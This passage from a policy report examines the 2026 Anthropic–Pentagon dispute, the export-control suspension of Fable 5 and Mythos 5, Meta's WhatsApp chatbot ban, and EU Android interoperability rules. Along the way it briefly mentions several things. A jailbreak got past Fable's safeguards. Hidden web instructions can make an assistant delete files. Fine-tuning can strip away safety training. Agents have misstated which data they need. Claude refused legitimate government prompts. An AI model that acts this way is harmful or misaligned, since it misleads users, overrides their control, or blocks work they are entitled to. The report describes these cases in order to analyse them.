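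The partners agreed to a special usage policy for this work that was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited the two disputed uses. The same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the policy as a purely contractual limit. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the policy by technical means. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything. On classified networks, contractors ran the model on isolated systems, where Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down.

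Anthropic therefore controlled how it trained Claude Gov and what the contracts said, but none of the layers in between. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. The trained refusal stopped a government user immediately, but the ban on mass surveillance depended on the partners and the Pentagon keeping their word, unless Claude's training happened to make it refuse as well.

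### The two exceptions

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction, and Anthropic gave up all but two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, they had 180 days to do so.

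Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons work and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The second surveillance argument is stronger because it would still apply if Claude made no mistakes.

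The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, the exceptions only repeated existing law and military policy. But the Pentagon can change its own policies, as ASIS International points out. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about what Claude would do in 2026 than about who could change the rule later. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it.

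That worry had some basis. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. Anthropic said it had never sought a role in military decisions and had proposed contract language to that effect. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to treat the supplier as a possible saboteur.

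Michael's account also suggests that Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions to the bans, but wanted to be the one to grant them.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private firms to meet defence needs, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

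Anthropic refused on 26 February. It pointed out that its contracts with the department had never included the two uses. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed formal designations on 3 March, using powers Congress had created to keep saboteurs and spies out of sensitive systems. The government had never before applied such a designation to an American company. Negotiations were still under way, and on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here". Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products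 within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

### Two courts, opposite rulings

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had relied on two laws, each with its own procedure for court challenges, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains.

| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (section 4713) |
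| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

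In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government had first argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with Claude after delivery. By August it had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its assertion that it couldn't trust the company. The government's lawyers had already admitted in March that Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all".

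The judges in Washington gave the Pentagon much more latitude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing Claude's continued use as a national security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

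The ruling worries other suppliers too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic has petitioned for a rehearing, claiming that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

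The petition was still pending in late November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. The courts have not been asked to decide whether the two exceptions were wise. Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose a supplier that doesn't require them, and neither lawsuit would force the Pentagon to buy Claude.

### What rivals and intermediaries did

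Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands. The contract language OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes, but ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would supply the models only through the cloud, with its own safeguards running.

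OpenAI thus accepted a limit on weapons that changes with the government's own rules, which Anthropic refused to do. In return, OpenAI may have kept more technical control over its models on classified networks than Anthropic had over Claude. If OpenAI's technical safeguards work as it describes, its weaker contract could restrain the Pentagon more in practice than Anthropic's stricter one did.

It was the intermediaries who had signed Anthropic's usage policy, but they did not take over the negotiation. Palantir kept using Claude during the phase-out and expected to add other models. Microsoft, Google and Amazon continued to offer Claude to customers for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The government's lawyers later agreed in court that contractors could use Claude for such work. But trade associations told the district court that their members didn't know whether they could still host Claude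 alongside other models for purely commercial customers.

Some companies went further than the law required. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious distributor can therefore spread a government's ban well beyond its legal limits, because checking every use of a model takes more work than removing it.

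### Choosing who gets Mythos

Anthropic had much firmer control over its next important model. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and decided not to release it to the public. It gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their own products before attackers had a similar tool. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds, but they could offer this one only to customers Anthropic had approved.

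Access widened in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same newer underlying model, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Extra safeguards in Fable 5 allowed Anthropic to offer the general public a stronger model. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5 and limited it to a smaller group that it chose.

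Anthropic also required customers who used Fable to let it keep their data for 30 days, so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. It admitted that this hurt it with customers. Apple had insisted that OpenAI not keep data from people who use ChatGPT in Siri without an account. Anthropic's retention rule is good evidence that a developer can impose an unwelcome data norm when customers want a model badly enough. The restricted release is weaker evidence about who wins a dispute, because the platform companies had no known objection to it and got early access themselves.

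### The order of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its older models stayed available.

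Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department based the order on export controls, citing national security. The department's export control powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as a "deemed export", so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, but neither it nor Anthropic identifies the exact provision.

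Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, in which a user asks Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Officials did not publish their evidence, so this account comes from the company with the most to lose. Still, Anthropic had conceded at launch that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, hardly any frontier model could stay on sale.

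Distributors had no more say than Anthropic. A company whose software sent requests to Fable 5 lost access to the model even if all its users were American. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for hidden dependence on the two models, such as through software that switches automatically to a developer's latest release, and to check whether another provider was still routing requests to either model.

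Anthropic later restored access. By late August, as Judge Lin noted, the government was talking to Anthropic about using Mythos in several sensitive settings, even while it defended the Pentagon's designation in court.

Anthropic could obey within hours because it controlled access to the models. It could not have done so with open-weight models. Anthropic had used that control to choose its customers in April, and in June it allowed the government to cut off everyone through a single company.

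### The price of refusing

Anthropic lost its Pentagon agreement, and several civilian agencies stopped using Claude. It told the district court that it had expected its public-sector business to bring in several hundred million dollars in annual recurring revenue in 2026 and to be worth billions within five years. More than a hundred corporate customers raised concerns with it, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled. Anthropic was seeking an injunction, so it had a strong incentive to stress the damage. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, a small fraction of what Microsoft alone was on course to pay for Claude. Anthropic could afford to refuse largely because it had other ways to reach paying users.

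In the earlier bargaining example, neither firm can change the other's outside option. A phone maker that dislikes a developer's terms can drop the developer's model, but it can't order other companies to do the same. The Pentagon tried to weaken Anthropic's outside option when Hegseth publicly told military contractors to stop buying from the company for any purpose.

In return, Anthropic kept its rule and never authorised Claude for either use. The Pentagon stopped being a customer, as the prediction about non-negotiable rules would suggest. It is much more doubtful that the refusal protected the public, because the Pentagon can use other developers' models and Anthropic could not have detected a breach of its own ban. ASIS International quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had set rules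 for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Such rules would also bind the Pentagon when it used a competitor's model.

The government could override both developers and distributors to restrict a model. It could exclude Claude from military work, subject to the pending appeal, and stop the sale of Fable 5 within hours. But it did not get Anthropic to permit more uses of its models. It might have tried to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, but Hegseth chose to blacklist it instead, so no court has had to decide whether the government can force a developer to supply a model for a use the developer considers unsafe.

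## WhatsApp's chatbot ban and the laws that open channels

In October 2025, Meta decided that its own assistant, Meta AI, would be the only general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, which it owns. Competition regulators in Europe and Brazil made it readmit the others, using state power to bring developers back into a channel, whereas the Pentagon had used it to push one out. The regulators' orders protect competition, but they also affect safety norms, because a distributor that is not allowed to refuse a model loses its strongest means of making the developer change it.

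### What Meta banned

Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API, which an airline might use to send boarding passes. AI firms used the same interface to offer chatbots that people could message like any other contact. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms and gave existing services until 15 January 2026 to comply.

The new clause, which 9to5Mac quotes, covers "AI Providers", including makers of large language models and general-purpose assistants. It bars them from the interface when AI is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" on offer. An airline could keep a bot that answers baggage questions, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT. Meta decides borderline cases "in its sole discretion".

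Meta said it had built the interface for businesses to serve their customers, and that the chatbots' message traffic was straining its systems. It did not present the ban as a safety measure, and the terms did not let rivals qualify by passing a safety test. A safety argument would have been awkward for Meta because Reuters had reported in August 2025 that the company's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and said it had removed those passages.

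PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* lists OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft among the firms that lost access to WhatsApp's three billion users. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there, far fewer than use its own apps. Small firms had more to lose. The EU investigation began with complaints from the developer of the Poke.com assistant, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish competitor, according to GDN Online.

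The ban didn't change any developer's rules, but it determined whose rules applied to chatbot conversations on WhatsApp. In December 2025, a teenager who asked ChatGPT about self-harm on WhatsApp got an answer under OpenAI's root rules. From mid-January 2026, the only assistant she could ask there, in most countries, was Meta's.

### Three authorities and a fee

Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. escadas reports in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* that the authority widened the case to cover the new terms and then imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. In January, Brazil's authority, CADE, ordered Meta to suspend the policy, according to a timeline by Visito AI, a software vendor.

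| Date | Authorities | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | | Announces the ban |
| December 2025 | Italy imposes interim measures; the European Commission opens its own investigation | |
| January 2026 | Brazil orders a suspension | Applies the ban, but exempts Italian and then Brazilian numbers |
| February 2026 | The Commission sends Meta its first objections | Starts charging chatbot firms in Italy |
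| March 2026 | | Readmits chatbots in the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA), for a fee; starts charging in Brazil |
| April 2026 | The Commission objects to the fee | |
| May 2026 | | Stops charging in the EEA |
| June 2026 | The Commission orders free access | Says it will appeal |

Meta's fee shows how a price can have the same effect as a ban. Press reports put it at roughly 5 to 13 euro cents a message, depending on the country. Meta charged for every message, so an answer split into three cost three times as much. Twenty messages would have cost a chatbot firm between about €1 and €2.65, which is hard to recover from someone using a free service. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors", according to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*.

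The order of 9 June gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains that Meta appeared to be abusing a dominant position in messaging, and that smaller assistants might not survive until a final decision. The order can last until June 2029, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys. The Commission had imposed interim measures only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

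Meta replied that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay. That complaint has become somewhat stronger since 1 October, when Meta resumed charging all businesses for replies to customers. A hotel in Lisbon now pays to answer a guest whom a chatbot firm can answer for free.

The legal basis is also open to challenge. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* notes that the Commission must eventually prove that access to WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants, not just attractive. That is hard to argue for OpenAI, given ChatGPT's success on its own website and apps, but access may be indispensable to a firm like Agentik. Steptoe also notes that an EU court suspended similar interim measures against the data company IMS Health in 2001. According to MLex's *Meta's interim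 order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission's full decision was published in October, and in it the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressure justified excluding them.

For now, Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) allows general-purpose assistants only where the law compels Meta to accept them. Their developers have free access in the EEA and, since 15 October 2026, in Türkiye, but must pay in Brazil. The ban still applies everywhere else, so a developer may offer its chatbot on WhatsApp to someone with an Irish number but not to someone with a British one. Meta has conceded only what each authority could force from it, which suggests it still wants the ban.

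### The American limits on Gemini deals

US courts have taken a milder approach to Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely by paying phone makers, carriers and browser makers to make it the default. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, the economist Scott Morton (2026) says those deals cost tens of billions of dollars a year. She argues that the deals deprived rival search engines of the queries they needed to improve, and that the same could happen with assistants.

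Mehta's remedy of September 2025 therefore covers Gemini as well as search. Google may not sign exclusive contracts for the Gemini app or require phone makers to carry it as a condition of getting Google's app store. It may still pay for placement, as it had been paying Samsung to preinstall Gemini since January 2025. In December 2025, Mehta limited default deals to one year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department cross-appealed in February. Google asked the court to pause its duties to share data with competitors, but not the limits on its contracts.

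This remedy leaves distributors free to reject a model. Samsung can carry Gemini alongside a rival, switch after a year or refuse an assistant it considers unsafe. The remedy probably gives Samsung more influence over safety norms by widening its choice of suppliers. European law can reduce a channel owner's influence, because it may require the owner to admit a supplier it would rather keep out.

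### Opening Android to rival assistants

The Digital Markets Act is a 2022 EU law that imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other companies need to reach customers. Article 6(7) requires the owner of a designated operating system to give outside firms free access to the same features its own services use. The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what this means for AI on Android, which runs on about 60% of EU users' phones. It adopted a binding decision on 16 July.

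An assistant needs several kinds of access to be as useful as Gemini. Users must be able to call it up easily, but holding down the home button on an Android phone brings up Google's tools. It needs context, such as the flight number in an e-mail. Scott Morton explains that Android's central index of data from apps was open only to the one assistant set as the default. An assistant must also be able to act in other apps and run in the background without the system cutting it off.

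The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open. Most are due by August 2027, and support for several assistants listening for their own wake words is due a year later. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), a companion decision lets chatbots with search functions obtain anonymised Google search data from January 2027.

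Google asked the EU's General Court on 28 September to annul the Android decision, according to Digital Policy Alert. Google argues that the Commission's orders would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks (Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). The appeal does not automatically suspend the decision. The Commission has not issued an equivalent decision for assistants on the iPhone, and Scott Morton thinks Apple's compliance should determine whether the Commission also investigates Apple's Gemini deal with Google.

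### Whether "integrity" covers harmful answers

The Act lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop outside access from compromising the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features. The gatekeeper has to justify these measures. How much safety enforcement it can still do on an open channel depends on this exception.

Its wording fits some dangers much better than others. If a hidden instruction in a web page makes an assistant change system settings or delete files, the phone no longer works as its owner intended, and "integrity" naturally describes what it has lost. The word fits less well when an assistant gives a suicidal teenager terrible advice, because the operating system is still working properly.

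In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission read the exception narrowly. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as justifications but chose only integrity. Unlike Article 6(4), which covers outside apps and app stores, Article 6(7) does not separately mention measures that help users protect their security. If security does not automatically qualify under Article 6(7), harmful content is even less likely to qualify.

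The Android decision gives Google more freedom to set conditions. For five sensitive features, including control of other apps and access to their stored data, Google may require an assistant to be certified first. The certification conditions can address risks from the agent and the model, for example by requiring the developer to harden its assistant against attack. If Google has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm to users, it may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant.

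That last power isn't expressly limited to security. It might cover an assistant that repeatedly coached people in self-harm, though no court has considered this. But suspension would only remove access to the five restricted features. The assistant could stay on the phone and keep giving the same advice when the user opened it. The exception is therefore a reasonable way to stop an assistant from taking harmful actions, but a poor way to stop it from saying harmful things.

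Apple raised a related problem in its response to the draft measures in May, objecting that Google would have to open its on-device models to everyone, including makers of "nudification" apps, with no clear way to exclude them. Those models are not among the five features that Google may restrict by certificate. The Commission answers that other EU law still applies, and that law now includes the ban on nudification apps. Google can probably refuse illegal uses on that basis. It is much less clear that Google can refuse a lawful companion app that handles distressed users badly. Google could still enforce its app store's content rules against such an app, but Android users can install apps from elsewhere.

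The WhatsApp order restores the old terms without adding a certification scheme. Meta can presumably still enforce the general conduct rules in those terms. If it wanted to add a new condition for chatbots, such as crisis support for teenagers, it would probably have to persuade the Commission that the condition was not another way to exclude chatbots.

### Who should judge a rival's safety

*Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), by Google security engineers, accepts certification in principle but objects to three parts of the decision. Live data from the microphone, camera and screen falls outside the scheme, so any app could ask for it. Users must be able to bypass the certificate requirement, and scammers are good at persuading people to ignore warnings. Outside certifiers could approve an assistant without Google's oversight, but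 Google would get the blame if it went wrong.

Some evidence supports the worry about consent. Apple cites a study in which 205 people decided what data to share with AI agents. Ninety per cent granted more access than the task needed, and nobody chose appropriately for every type of data. When an agent wrongly described unnecessary data as required, 78% of users went along with it. Apple concludes that the operating system itself should mediate sensitive requests, the idea behind the Trusted System Agent that Apple later offered the Commission.

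Regulators reply that Google competes with the assistants it would be vetting, and that a rule limiting access to trusted firms is hard to check when Google decides whom to trust. In the Apple decision, the Commission called such trust a subjective assessment that outsiders could not verify. Scott Morton adds that platforms have defeated earlier remedies by burying users' choices under permissions and warnings. The Commission therefore relies on users' consent, existing privacy and security law, and conditions that must be objective and non-discriminatory.

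Gatekeepers' records are another reason against leaving the judgment to them. Apple and Google had full discretion over their app stores but did not look for undressing apps. Apple's tracking rule is a more encouraging precedent, because its privacy protection remained in place after the European fines.

EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, proposed a compromise in April that would give everyone ordinary app-level access but require certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act for deep system access. The final decision is similar, except that Google writes the detailed criteria. Wolters Kluwer criticises this because the five restricted features are among the most valuable to a competitor, and terms like "advanced reasoning capabilities" are hard for the Commission to test. Google also approves the outside certifiers and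 appoints the body that hears appeals, which weakens its complaint about losing oversight, although a certifier could still approve an individual assistant that Google distrusted.

Google has the better argument about microphones and screens, where one deceptive app could do great damage and a consent prompt is weak protection. That doesn't mean Google alone should decide which competitors are safe. A useful check is whether the gatekeeper's own assistant has to pass the same test. Apple calls this a false equivalence because the platform's owner is responsible for the whole system. That responsibility may justify a different procedure for Gemini, but it hardly justifies a lower standard of resistance to hidden instructions. Google must publish its draft criteria by 1 February 2027. Outsiders can then compare what it requires of rivals with what Gemini already does.

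## Where regulators gain leverage: developer, distributor or both

The EU's orders on WhatsApp and Android limit which AI services a channel owner may refuse. Other laws instead hold a company responsible for what it lets through. A regulator deciding which company should have that responsibility has to estimate each company's oversight leverage, meaning how much the behaviour of deployed AI would change if that company were responsible.

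### When to hold a gatekeeper responsible

The usual starting point is a legal theory about people who could have stopped someone else's wrongdoing. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise someone who neither committed a wrong nor mainly profited from it, such as an accountant whose client commits fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied Kraakman's four conditions to the internet. In plainer words, they are:

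1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent people who deal with the gatekeeper.

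App stores meet most of these conditions for small "nudify" apps. The makers are numerous and easy to replace, so fining them one at a time would achieve little. Apple and Google mostly acted after outsiders complained, though searching a store for such apps takes little effort. App stores fall short on the third condition, because a store can remove an app but not a website that offers the same tool. Regulators have less need to act through Apple in xAI's case, because they know where to find xAI and can fine it directly, though Apple's threat to remove Grok probably had some effect.

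A cloud company that hosts a model can do more than a store because it processes every request. Microsoft already looks for repeated misuse on Azure, so legally requiring this would add little burden for most customers. It could be a heavy burden for customers with confidential material, who can currently apply to opt out. Someone determined to misuse a model can instead run an open-weight one on their own machines. Kraakman's third condition therefore holds much better for closed models, which only a few clouds offer.

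The owner of an operating system can reliably stop an assistant from reading messages or controlling other apps, and it can ask whether the user is a child during phone setup. It has much less control over whether the assistant gives bad advice. A duty to detect dangerous conversations could also force Apple to weaken the privacy of Private Cloud Compute for everyone.

Kraakman also distinguished between "bouncers", who turn people away on a simple test, "chaperones", who monitor a client through a continuing relationship, and "whistleblowers", who alert the authorities. App review mostly acts as a bouncer, which suits an app with one prohibited purpose. A general-purpose assistant needs a chaperone, because its behaviour can change with every update and prompt. The obvious chaperone is the company hosting the model, which is often the developer.

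A badly designed duty can discourage a company from checking at all. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases that had this effect. In 1991 a court cleared the online service CompuServe over a newsletter on its system because it believed CompuServe could not screen what people uploaded. In 1995 another court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as a publisher because it did screen messages. Congress soon overrode the second ruling. If reviewing an app made Apple liable for it, Apple would have a reason to review less. Requiring particular checks avoids that problem better than making a company liable for whatever the checks miss.

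Scholars disagree about how often gatekeeper liability is worthwhile. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that it is worthwhile only if it deters corporate wrongdoing more cheaply than direct liability, which is hard to show. Spier's *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025) argues that economics no longer justifies a broad liability shield for online platforms, because many of the harms fall on people outside the platform, many wrongdoers can't pay damages, platforms profit from engagement, and AI has made monitoring more feasible. These reasons fit the undressing apps closely but fit the leading model developers less well, since those companies are easy to find and can pay damages.

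In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) sees enforcement by private firms as a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that poor design creates unaccountable authority. Google's power to certify rival assistants on Android carries that risk, so the published criteria matter.

### How a duty on one firm changes the other's work

Kraakman's conditions mostly treat the supplier's behaviour as fixed. But a developer may do less to make its model safe if it knows its customers must meet a safety standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study this.

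The model has a developer of general-purpose AI (G) and a downstream firm (D) that adapts the technology for a particular use. D could be a phone maker or the maker of a companion app. The regulator first announces minimum safety levels, or "floors", for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to share the revenue. Next, G brings the technology to safety level *g*, and D raises it to a final level *s*. If either firm pulls out, both earn nothing.

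In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the firms invest in. Revenue is *r* times the final safety level, G's share of it is *δ*, and each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds:

- G's payoff = *δrs* − *c*₀*g*²
- D's payoff = (1 − *δ*)*rs* − *c*₁(*s* − *g*)²

As an illustration, the numbers here are invented. If *r* is 2, both cost terms are 1, and the revenue split is fixed at half each, the payoffs are *s* − *g*² for G and *s* − (*s* − *g*)² for D.

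Without regulation, D chooses last and takes *g* as given. Each small increase in safety earns D revenue at a rate of 1 and costs it 2(*s* − *g*), so D adds 0.5. G can predict this, so its payoff is *g* + 0.5 − *g*², which is highest when *g* is 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each firm earns 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.9 for D alone, below the 1.0 that the final product already reaches. G now knows that D must reach 0.9 even if G invests nothing. In that case D would earn 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, which is still better than pulling out, and G would earn 0.9 instead of 0.75. G therefore invests nothing, and safety falls to 0.9. With these numbers, any floor between 0.75 and 1.0 on D alone lowers safety in the same way.

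Floors of 0.6 for G and 1.2 for D work much better. G does the minimum, D adds another 0.6 to reach its floor, and each earns 1.2 − 0.36 = 0.84. The table adds two more cases calculated from the same formulas.

| Floor | G's safety level | Final safety | G's payoff | D's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 on D | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 on D | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0 |
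| 0.6 on G | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 on G and 1.2 on D | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A strict floor on D alone also produces safety of 1.2, but G then does just enough to keep D in the market, and D earns nothing. Any unexpected cost would drive D out. In practice, D would probably demand a larger share of the revenue, but this example holds the split fixed.

Both firms prefer the last row to the first, but without a regulator G has no reason to trust D's promise to keep to it, because D moves last. Once G has invested 0.6, D can stop at 1.1 and earn 0.85 instead of 0.84. That would leave G with 0.74, less than it earns with no agreement. A legal floor makes D's promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

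It matters here which firm the law makes responsible, because the firms can bargain over revenue but can't bind each other to a level of effort. It didn't matter in the earlier bargaining example, because the firms could agree on the norm itself.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in the one-attribute game with these cost curves, as long as both firms receive some revenue, there is always a weak floor on D alone that reduces safety. They also prove that a pair of floors slightly above what the firms would do unregulated can always make both firms better off and the product safer. The range of harmful floors is narrower when D keeps most of the revenue, so a weak duty on a dominant phone maker should be less likely to backfire than the same duty on a small app maker with little bargaining power. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms invest in performance as well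 as safety, and found both effects again.

This is theory, and no one has shown that an actual AI law backfired this way. The model assumes a regulator can measure safety as a single number and enforce the floor perfectly. It also assumes customers pay more for a safer product, but much of the harm in the cases above fell on people who weren't customers.

The assumption that D can only add safety may be the least realistic. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews research in which people cheaply removed a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, sometimes by accident and with harmless data. A floor on the developer alone therefore guarantees less than it does in the fourth row. Before imposing duties, regulators should ask whether developers would do less if app makers had to do more, and whether app makers could undo the safety work required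 of developers.

### Which firm current law binds

The main laws on AI developers and distributors in the EU, California and Texas regulate different firms for different risks.

| Law | Firms it binds | Main duties | Key dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Model developers | Documentation; for the most capable models, also risk assessment, incident reports and security | Duties since August 2025; EU enforcement since August 2026 |
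| EU AI Act: modified models | Firms that change a model substantially | Developers' duties, for the part they changed | As above |
| EU AI Act: AI products and their use | Makers and professional users of AI systems | Telling people about AI and AI-generated content; stricter rules for high-risk uses | Disclosure since August 2026; most stand-alone high-risk rules from December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
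| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Suicide protocols and protections for minors | In force since January 2026; annual reports from July 2027 |
| California AB 1043 | Operating systems, app stores and app makers | Passing on and using a signal of the user's age group | Set to apply from January 2027 |
| Texas SB 2420 | App stores and app makers | Age verification and parental consent | Due in January 2026; a judge blocked it in December 2025 and Texas appealed |

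#### The European Union

The AI Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops a model or AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. Apple is therefore the provider of Siri even though Google helped to build the models. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a bank. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that the Act also binds importers and "distributors". The Act uses "distributor" for a company that passes on someone else's system, so not every channel owner is one.

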